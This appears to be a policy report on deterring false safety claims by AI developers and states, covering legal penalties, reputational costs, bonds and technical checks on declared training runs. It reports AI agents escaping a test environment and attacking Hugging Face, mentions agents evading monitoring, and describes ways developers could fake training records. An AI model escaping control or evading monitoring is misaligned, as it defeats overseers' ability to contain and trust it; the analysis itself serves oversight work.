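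The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements and adds no penalty for lying. Under the earlier formula, if there is no penalty and a caught liar loses only the gain, a company can expect to gain from lying unless detection is certain. Any deterrent has to come from other laws or from damage to the company's business.

### The case for starting with voluntary audits

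There is still a reasonable case for the Accord, because nobody yet knows what a good AI audit looks like. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit and that experts disagree even about what access an auditor needs. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. If a law had mandated audits this year, it might have required documents rather than interviews. Voluntary audits let companies and auditors try several methods and drop the ones that fail.

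They can also start sooner. If the six companies meet the deadline, they will have hired auditors within about three months of signing, while the federal whistleblower bill has been pending since May 2025. The Accord mentions that its measures may eventually be worth turning into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules. Opinions differ on how much remains to be done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

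Early habits can last, which weakens this case. Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for 13 years when the experiment began, and they were still mostly worthless. A voluntary scheme also can't reach developers that refuse to join, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. Even in Gujarat, where factories risked closure if they skipped an audit, about 30 per cent of those in the experiment didn't submit one in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially heavy polluters were avoiding audits.

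The six companies could avoid some of this without waiting for a law. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to create a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests. The outside body would have few auditors to choose from. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and few organisations outside the leading developers have such people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely would at a company that trains frontier models. But longer assignments would also give the auditor more time to befriend the staff, a risk that embedded evaluators also face because they work alongside the staff every day.

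## What can a developer or a state lose if it is caught lying?

The White House Accord has no penalty for lying, so a developer caught misreporting has more to fear from existing laws and from its customers and investors. A state caught misreporting mainly has to fear how other governments will respond.

### Fines under the AI laws

California's SB 53 has the most direct ban. Its text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), forbids covered developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not misstate whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The law excuses a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely believed its own careless guess would still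 be liable.

SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The fine applies only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that lied about a covered model would break the law but face no fine under SB 53.

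New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first false statement or missing report and up to $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed limits of $10 million and $30 million in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can formally request information from companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a company intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

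The table below compares the maximum fines for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. The last column applies the earlier break-even formula to a lie worth $200 million, assuming the developer loses this gain when caught.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Time to earn it | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes | 99.5% |
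| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes | 98.5% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days | 25% |

If the developer keeps the $200 million, neither American fine would deter it even if detection were certain. One lie could count as several violations, but the fines would equal the gain only if there were 200 violations, each fined at SB 53's maximum.

The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since 2 August 2026, and its investigations usually take a year or more, so the first fine probably won't come soon. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which would take away much of the gain.

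An older case suggests that the Commission will punish a false technical claim, but only lightly. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it would link the accounts. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million, about 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue. The merger remained approved, so Facebook kept WhatsApp, which it had agreed to buy for $19 billion.

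### California's complaints against OpenAI

An early complaint under SB 53 depended on the wording of a developer's own safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

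If a court agreed that the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI could argue that any claim to have followed it was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers write their own frameworks, so SB 53 gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to violate or lie about. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of its AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models in secure environments under robust monitoring. According to Bonta, the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out, and later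 admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. Under the law, for example, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI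 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The unfair competition law may prove the more expensive of the two for a liar. The maximum penalty is ordinarily $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every deceptive message as a separate violation. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading patients and doctors about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeal court reduced this to $302 million. A developer that made a false safety claim to millions of Californian customers could have its penalty calculated in a similar way. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question, on top of any penalty.

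Other general laws can apply. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully tells a federal agency a material lie can go to prison for up to five years, even if the law didn't require them to tell the agency anything. A federal court can also fine an offender twice the gain from the crime, which would be $400 million for the $200 million lie. But prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knew the statement was false. That is hard when the statement is a test result and the defence can call an expert who would have run the test the same way.

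### Overstating AI to investors

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and regulators use the term "AI washing" for false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC $225,000 and $175,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had falsely said that it used its clients' data in an AI system that picked investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a product that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the product eliminated human order-taking, but most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

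Individuals risk more, including prison. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

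A company selling shares to the public takes on a stricter duty. It files a registration statement before the sale, and if the statement contains a material falsehood, investors can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. In an amended registration statement filed in November 2026, Anthropic warned that harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by several advocacy groups against Anthropic and four other developers.

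Securities law can make a developer more frank about danger, because investors can't easily sue over a risk it has disclosed. But investors can recover only their own losses. If a developer hides a dangerous capability and the harm falls on people who don't own its shares, its share price may hardly move.

### When does a liar lose its customers?

Fines may matter less than lost business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why firms keep promises that no court will enforce. In their model, customers who can't judge quality in advance pay a price above the cost of production. A firm that cheats them saves money once, but loses this extra income on all its future sales. If the extra income is π a year and the firm discounts the future at a rate r, it is worth π/r, and the firm stays honest as long as

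π/r > g,

where g is the gain from cheating. A developer that earns an extra $50 million a year and discounts at 20 per cent has $250 million to lose, enough to deter a $200 million lie that is certain to come out. This future income is a reputational bond. If only a tenth of customers would leave, however, the bond is worth just $25 million. It is also worth little to a developer that expects to go bankrupt next year, or to be so far ahead of its rivals that customers will have nowhere else to go.

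*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) measured the losses of 585 American companies that the SEC had pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, and the companies lost far more in stock market value. For every dollar that false accounts had added to a company's value, the company lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Only 36 cents of the $3.08 came from expected legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues attributed $2.71 to damaged reputation, which they expected to reduce the companies' sales and raise their borrowing costs.

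The study calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the accounting correction and the legal penalties from the fall in share price, so the figure may also include the effect of other bad news, such as the discovery that the managers were incompetent. Even so, the estimated loss was 7.5 times the legal penalties, and the true loss would probably still be much larger than the penalties if it were only half the estimate.

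Managers were also punished. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts. By the end of enforcement, 93 per cent had lost their jobs, and 28 per cent faced criminal charges. This matters because the person who signs a false declaration may care more about their career than about the company's share price.

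The pattern is very different for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke American environmental laws also lost value when the news came out, but only by roughly what the legal penalties and clean-up would cost them. There was little sign of a further loss from damage to their reputations.

This is probably because people stop investing in or lending to a company whose accounts they can't trust, whereas people who live downstream of a factory usually aren't its customers. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found the same pattern in Britain. Financial firms that had wronged their customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the size of their fines, while those that had wronged third parties had no detectable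 reputational loss.

A developer that falsely tells a regulator its model can't help with a cyberattack resembles the polluter, because it endangers the owners of other computer systems rather than its customers. Paying customers may even prefer the more capable model. The developer's reputation should therefore suffer much more from overstating capabilities to customers than from understating them to regulators, so legal penalties have to provide most of the deterrent against hiding danger.

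Some lies harm customers as well as the public. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems needs to know whether the agent evades monitoring, so a lie about this would harm the bank as well as outsiders. Volkswagen's customers had also bought its cars believing the emissions results. Governments can also penalise a lie as customers. American agencies can already bar a contractor from federal work, generally for up to three years, for offences that include making false statements. If a developer earned $2 billion a year in profit from government contracts, a three-year ban would cost it up to $6 billion, ten times the EU's maximum fine in the table above.

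A government that depends on a developer's model for its own defence may hesitate to stop using it, even after catching the developer lying. Private developers have no publicly traded share price that could fall after a scandal, but their investors will still ask about the scandal before the next funding round.

### How would a money bond work?

A regulator that doubts whether a developer will be able or willing to pay a fine can ask for the money first. A bond is money or another asset that a company sets aside in advance and forfeits if it breaks its promise. American coal mines have had to post one since the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977:

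1. **Amount.** Before mining starts, the regulator estimates what it would cost to restore the land if the company disappeared. The company posts a bond for that sum.
2. **Holder.** The regulator may hold cash or other assets. More often a surety, a firm that guarantees other companies' obligations for a fee, promises to pay.
3. **Trigger.** The company forfeits the bond if it fails to restore the land as its permit requires.
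4. **Judge.** The regulator decides whether this has happened, and the company can appeal.
5. **Release.** The regulator can release up to 60 per cent once the company has refilled and reshaped the land, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest for at least five years after planting, or ten in dry regions, in case the plants die.

Bonds can change behaviour. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds. About 6 per cent of producers left the market at once, and they tended to be small firms with poor environmental records. Environmental damage fell sharply, partly because the rule drove out firms that could not have paid for the damage they caused.

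In coal mining, bonds have sometimes been too small to cover the cost of restoring the land. The 1977 law let financially strong companies "self-bond", or promise to pay without setting anything aside. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion in outstanding self-bonds. Wyoming, which held $411 million of these from Alpha, settled for a priority claim to only $61 million during the bankruptcy. Ordinary bonds can fall short too. In 2021 the environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated that restoring mines in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, against about $3.8 billion in bonds. Regulators have reason to set bonds too low, since a high one may close a mine and put local people out of work.

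Most proposals for AI have concerned compensation for harm. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests compulsory liability insurance. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if the developer had risked a catastrophe too large to insure. Anthropic's warning about the insurance industry shows why uninsurable risks matter.

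A bond against lying could be much smaller, because it only has to match the fine that would deter the lie. That fine was $1 billion in the earlier example, where the developer keeps its $200 million gain and the regulator catches one lie in five. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, a surety would charge $15 million a year for a bond of that size. It would probably also inspect the developer's records before agreeing, which would give the regulator a second check on them. If the surety had to pay out, it would try to recover the money from the developer, so the developer would still bear the loss unless it was bankrupt.

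It is harder to define when a developer should forfeit its bond. Anyone can see that a hillside hasn't been restored, but experts may disagree about whether a developer tested its model properly. Forfeiture could more safely depend on a number. For instance, a developer could lose its bond if a training run is found to have used over 10 per cent more FLOP than declared. The developer and its surety would both fight very hard over $1 billion, so the judge should be a panel that neither the developer nor the regulator can replace once a dispute begins.

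How long the regulator held a bond would depend on the claim. It could return a bond on a claim about a training run once an auditor had matched the logs to the electricity and cloud bills. It might keep a bond on a test result for two years after the model's release, by which time outside users would probably have found any ability the developer had hidden. A claim about how a company uses a model internally would need a bond for as long as the company uses the model.

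### What happens to a state after detection?

Iklé argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961), written while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, that a state thinking of cheating fears the response to detection more than detection itself. That response may be weak because the injured government cannot publish its evidence, its voters do not want to pay for more weapons, or its allies prefer to believe the cheat's excuses. In March 1935, for example, Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than the treaty allowed.

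One remedy is to agree on the response beforehand and make it automatic. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions but included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach to the Security Council. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not stop the old ones from returning if Britain, France or the United States vetoed the resolution to keep them lifted.

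Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the procedure began. It worked as its drafters intended, but the punishment was neither quick nor universal. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's uranium limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and the Europeans waited until a few weeks before their right to restore sanctions expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Russia and China declared the restored sanctions invalid, and China was buying most of Iran's oil exports. Snapback removed the need for a vote to punish Iran, but a country still had to start it, and other countries had to apply the sanctions.

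An AI agreement could punish lying by cutting off the liar's access to chips. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a handful of other places control the main steps in making the most advanced AI chips, so their governments could cut off supplies without the Security Council's approval. But a cut-off would not affect chips a country already has. A country with a million H100s could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. It would fall behind only as its rivals installed newer chips and its own wore out.

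The threat also works only if the liar still has something to lose. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. To deter false declarations by threatening to cut off chips, it would first have to let China buy more of them, and China would have to believe that honest reporting would keep the sales going. China could make a similar threat with rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need and that are mostly refined in China.

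The most believable response may be for the other side to stop limiting itself. Under the law of treaties, a state can suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a serious breach. It needs no permission from third countries, and the cheat will expect it to follow through because it may be glad to be free of the limits. However, this hurts only a state that wanted its rival to keep to the limits. If a state has secretly trained a model that puts it a year ahead, it still has that lead when its rival is released from the treaty.

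The release can be partial. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons, with a clause that let them build bigger ones if a country outside the treaty did so. In February 1938 they asked Japan to confirm that it was keeping to the limit. Japan refused to say, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the Yamato, of about 64,000 tons, so the new limit was too low to match it. But the three countries kept some limits among themselves, and they could act without proving what Japan was building.

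### Does punishing lies reward silence?

An obvious objection to penalties for false statements is that they don't punish silence. Japan did not lie about its battleships, because it said nothing about them. If a false number risks a $600 million fine and a missing number carries no fine, a developer with bad test results will leave the number out, or write only that it "tested the model extensively".

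In theory, the audience can solve this by assuming the worst. Suppose a model's danger could be anything from 0 to 100, and the public assumes that a silent developer's model is average, at 50. Every developer with a lower score will then publish it. The silent ones now average 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish as well, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out this reasoning. Real audiences are more trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that people in laboratory games weren't suspicious enough of silence, so those with bad results often kept them hidden. The reasoning also requires the audience to know that the silent developer has a result to hide.

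The better answer is to make disclosure compulsory. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and it caps the penalty at $1 million whether a document is missing or false. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent also applies both to companies that don't answer a request for information and to those that answer falsely.

A missing report is also much easier to detect than a false one. If the regulator notices every time, a fine just above $200 million is enough to deter a developer that would gain $200 million by staying silent. SB 53's $1 million fine is far too small. Forbidding the release of a model until its report arrives would be simpler, because a developer that wanted to release early would gain nothing by staying silent.

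Developers can comply with disclosure laws and still reveal very little. SB 53 requires them to summarise assessments made under their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework leaves out an awkward test has no result to report. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. In the United States, companies can challenge reporting duties as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report a number, such as FLOP or a test score, would probably be easier to defend than a duty to give an opinion about risk.

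A company can also resist a direct order. California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state's November complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI may have judged that a lawsuit would harm it less than a full answer.

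States could borrow the naval treaty's approach to silence. An AI treaty might set a date for each declaration and let the other side raise its own training limit by a fixed amount, say a quarter, for every month the declaration is late. Neither side would have to accuse the other of lying, because both could see that the declaration had not arrived.

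## Can a false report about a declared training run be caught?

The first check on a declared training run is simple arithmetic. In its technical report on V3, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the estimated training compute is 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

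The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. The H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the H800 calculates as fast, the chips could have done at most 10²⁵ FLOP in the declared time. DeepSeek's figures imply that they did about a third of that, which is plausible, since developers commonly reach about half of the maximum.

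This check would have caught a large lie. If DeepSeek had declared a tenth of the hours, its chips would have had to run at more than three times their peak. But the check might have missed a claim of half the hours, which would also have looked possible because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast. The check can also lead to a false accusation if someone multiplies by all 671 billion parameters. That gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what the chips could have done in the declared hours at their 16-bit peak.

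The figures are consistent with each other, but outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for most of them. They can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but not the tokens or the hours. A developer that halved both of those would still pass the consistency check. DeepSeek says its total leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also trained V3 partly on reasoning generated by R1, another of its models, and the total presumably leaves out R1's training too. No calculation on published figures can reveal a run that the developer didn't mention.

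### Replaying parts of a training run

A stronger check requires the developer to keep a record of the training that it can't rewrite later. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system of this kind, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out and tested ways to check the record. In outline:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.
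2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. It sends the regulator a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives an evaluator the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The evaluator confirms that the checkpoints match the hashes.
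4. The evaluator picks segments of the run at random. It starts from the checkpoint before each segment, repeats the declared training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The developer in the first section spent 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and another 4 × 10²⁴ on later training but declared only the pretraining. If the regulator has a hash of the released model, it will see that the declared history ends at different weights. To hide this, the developer has to invent checkpoints that lead to the released model in too few steps. When the evaluator repeats the training between two invented checkpoints, it will get weights that don't match the second. If 100 of the 1,000 segments between checkpoints are false, replaying 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false one.

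A cleverer developer could declare that training began from weights that already contained the results of a secret run. The agreed seed prevents this by fixing the starting weights. The developer could also join the histories of two different runs, leaving only one false segment where they meet. Thirty replays would find it only 3 per cent of the time, so the evaluator needs another test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

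Choi and colleagues found a way to check a developer's claims about its training data, based on how models memorise. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. In experiments on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters, this advantage was largest at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the text, then faded. An evaluator can therefore measure how much the model improved between two checkpoints on each passage it supposedly trained on in that interval, and on passages kept out of training. Passages the developer skipped should score like the unseen ones, so about a tenth of them should fall within the range of the lowest-scoring tenth of unseen passages. If only 4 per cent of the supposed training passages score that low, the developer skipped at most about 40 per cent of them.

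These checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing cost of the original run. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 36,000 chip-hours, or $72,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Repeating the entire run would cost $5.6 million, and a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all its developers combined.

### Why replays don't match exactly

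Rerunning even an honest developer's training won't give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips often add numbers in whatever order they become available, because this is faster, and the small differences build up over a training run.

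The evaluator therefore has to accept a close match. Choi and colleagues measure the error by dividing the gap between the replayed and declared checkpoints by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the replay ended half a unit from the declared checkpoint, the error is 5 per cent. Some experiments suggest that the random variation is small compared with the errors cheating causes. Baker and colleagues add that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on computers that gave the same result every time, though on most AI chips this would slow training down.

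The same review found several weaknesses in replay that the original experiments had not covered. A dishonest developer could hide finished weights in its training data and write a program that copies them into the model while appearing to train it. An evaluator who ran the program would get the declared result, and could catch the deception only by inspecting the code or checking that the program has the normal structure of a training program.

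Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, leaves a larger gap. The model produces much of its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of that data beforehand. The missing 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example came from this kind of training. A regulator can still ask for the attempts, scores and checkpoints and replay some of them, but without a fixed data order it loses one of its best defences against an invented training history. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure.

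### Accounting for every chip-hour

Replay can show that the declared training produced the declared model, but the same chips may also have trained something else. To find out, an inspector can use compute accounting, which means adding up all the work a data centre has declared and comparing it with the work its chips could have done.

Suppose a data centre runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days, a total of 43.2 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would do about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the declared jobs add up to only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they account for 34.7 million chip-hours. The other 8.5 million would be enough to train the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example.

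The weak point is the assumption that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If the developer's engineers reached 50 per cent, the chips did 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could declare 6.2 × 10²⁵ of this, appear to account for every chip-hour, and hide a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁵. An inspector can guard against this by assuming 50 per cent, but then an honest developer that reached only 40 per cent would seem to be hiding a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such developers become more efficient, which would also lower their electricity bills.

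Power meters offer a second estimate. They show whether chips are busy and roughly how much they are calculating, but the relationship between power use and computation depends on the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day. Chips also record their own power use and temperature, but the owner's software reports these readings and could falsify them, so inspectors would want separate meters.

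Inspectors could also compare power use and network traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. Nobody yet knows how easily a cheat could imitate that pattern.

A developer can also invent work to fill the gap, for example by declaring the same job twice or adding calculations it never ran to the declared program. Inspectors can look for duplicates and replay some of the intermediate results. They can also check whether the work makes sense. An AI company that says it spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would need to explain why.

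Given these uncertainties, compute accounting is good at finding large diversions at known data centres, but it will probably miss a run that used 2 per cent of a cluster. It can't cover undeclared data centres.

### What if the chips supposedly only run models?

A treaty might limit training while letting states use their existing models freely. A state could then declare that a data centre only runs models (inference). Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so inspectors couldn't confirm the declaration by counting chips.

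Training a model takes much more communication between chips than answering questions with it, because the chips have to keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights. Chips that answer questions need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

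Suppose the link out of each group carries one megabyte per second, enough for about 250,000 tokens per second at four bytes each. One set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte and would take more than 11 days to send over that link. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

However, engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If a developer compressed the corrections a hundredfold, each exchange would take less than three hours. Training might then become practical if exchanges were needed only every few hundred steps. A single group of chips can also train a model alone. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 128 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about seven and a half months.

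Reinforcement learning causes a more basic problem because much of the computing can be inference, in which the model attempts tasks. A state could run a model on thousands of chips to answer problems, send the answers out as text through the slow links, and train on the best ones at another site. A declaration that those chips only run models would be true but misleading. A treaty would need to cover how the answers are used as well as what the chips do.

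Another option is to use chips that can't train models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a shorter 2026 account of Scher and Thiergart's work, notes that companies already sell chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient for pretraining, but a determined state might still pretrain models on them. The proposed chips would have to make training impossible by design.

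### Six layers of checks

No single method here is reliable enough for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. They based their assessment on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it could expose a false report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the jobs they ran | Existing features are probably hackable |
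| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips or servers for comparison with declared jobs | Nobody has a reliable method of making the comparison |
| Power meters and other sensors, with replay | Inspectors account for chip-hours and repeat some of the work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a lie | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff contradict the declaration or each other | Some people lie well |
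| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the truth | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The last three could start soonest because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The security record of chips is especially discouraging. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in the technology that it and AMD use to protect data during computation and in the components their chips' security depends on. Manufacturers can't repair some kinds of flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

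Research on the alternatives has been cheap by comparison. One of the better-known designs attaches a secure processor to each AI chip to monitor the chip's activity. Funders granted $4.1 million for research on this design in 2024, less than the rental cost of DeepSeek-V3's training. That year, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. MIRI still described the design as a proposal in 2026.

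Several weak layers could add up to a strong check. If each of the six catches 30 per cent of false reports, and they fail independently, together they catch 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶). In the earlier arms control example, a state with a 20 per cent chance of arming secretly complied only if the detection probability was at least 87.5 per cent, so six such layers would be just enough.

But the layers share weaknesses. The technical ones all rely on hardware that an untrustworthy supplier may have tampered with, and whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence all become less useful if a state involves only a few carefully vetted people. Suppose the cheat can evade all six layers in half of all cases, and each layer catches 60 per cent of the rest. Each layer still catches 30 per cent overall, but together they now catch only about 50 per cent.

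Layers of verification can also strengthen each other. A state that wants to tamper with chips or meters needs engineers to do it, and each of them is another person who might reveal the tampering.

A cheat will also look for the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors catch 88 per cent of lies about known data centres but find only 20 per cent of secret data centres, a state that can afford a secret data centre will build one.

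### Who builds equipment that both sides trust?

Replay requires the developer's data, code and weights, which the developer will not hand to a rival. Baker and colleagues describe a shared computing site that could solve this problem. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust the result. The inspected side guards the room around them and controls everything that leaves, so it can let out only a short answer, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent". The room may need metal shielding to block radio signals.

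An automatic test can run at such a site without anyone seeing the secrets, but it will catch only the tricks its programmers foresaw. A human inspector can investigate anything odd but will remember the code afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might eventually do the inspector's job, because the two sides could wipe its memory when it finished. The two sides would first have to agree on an agent that neither had secretly trained to ignore certain violations.

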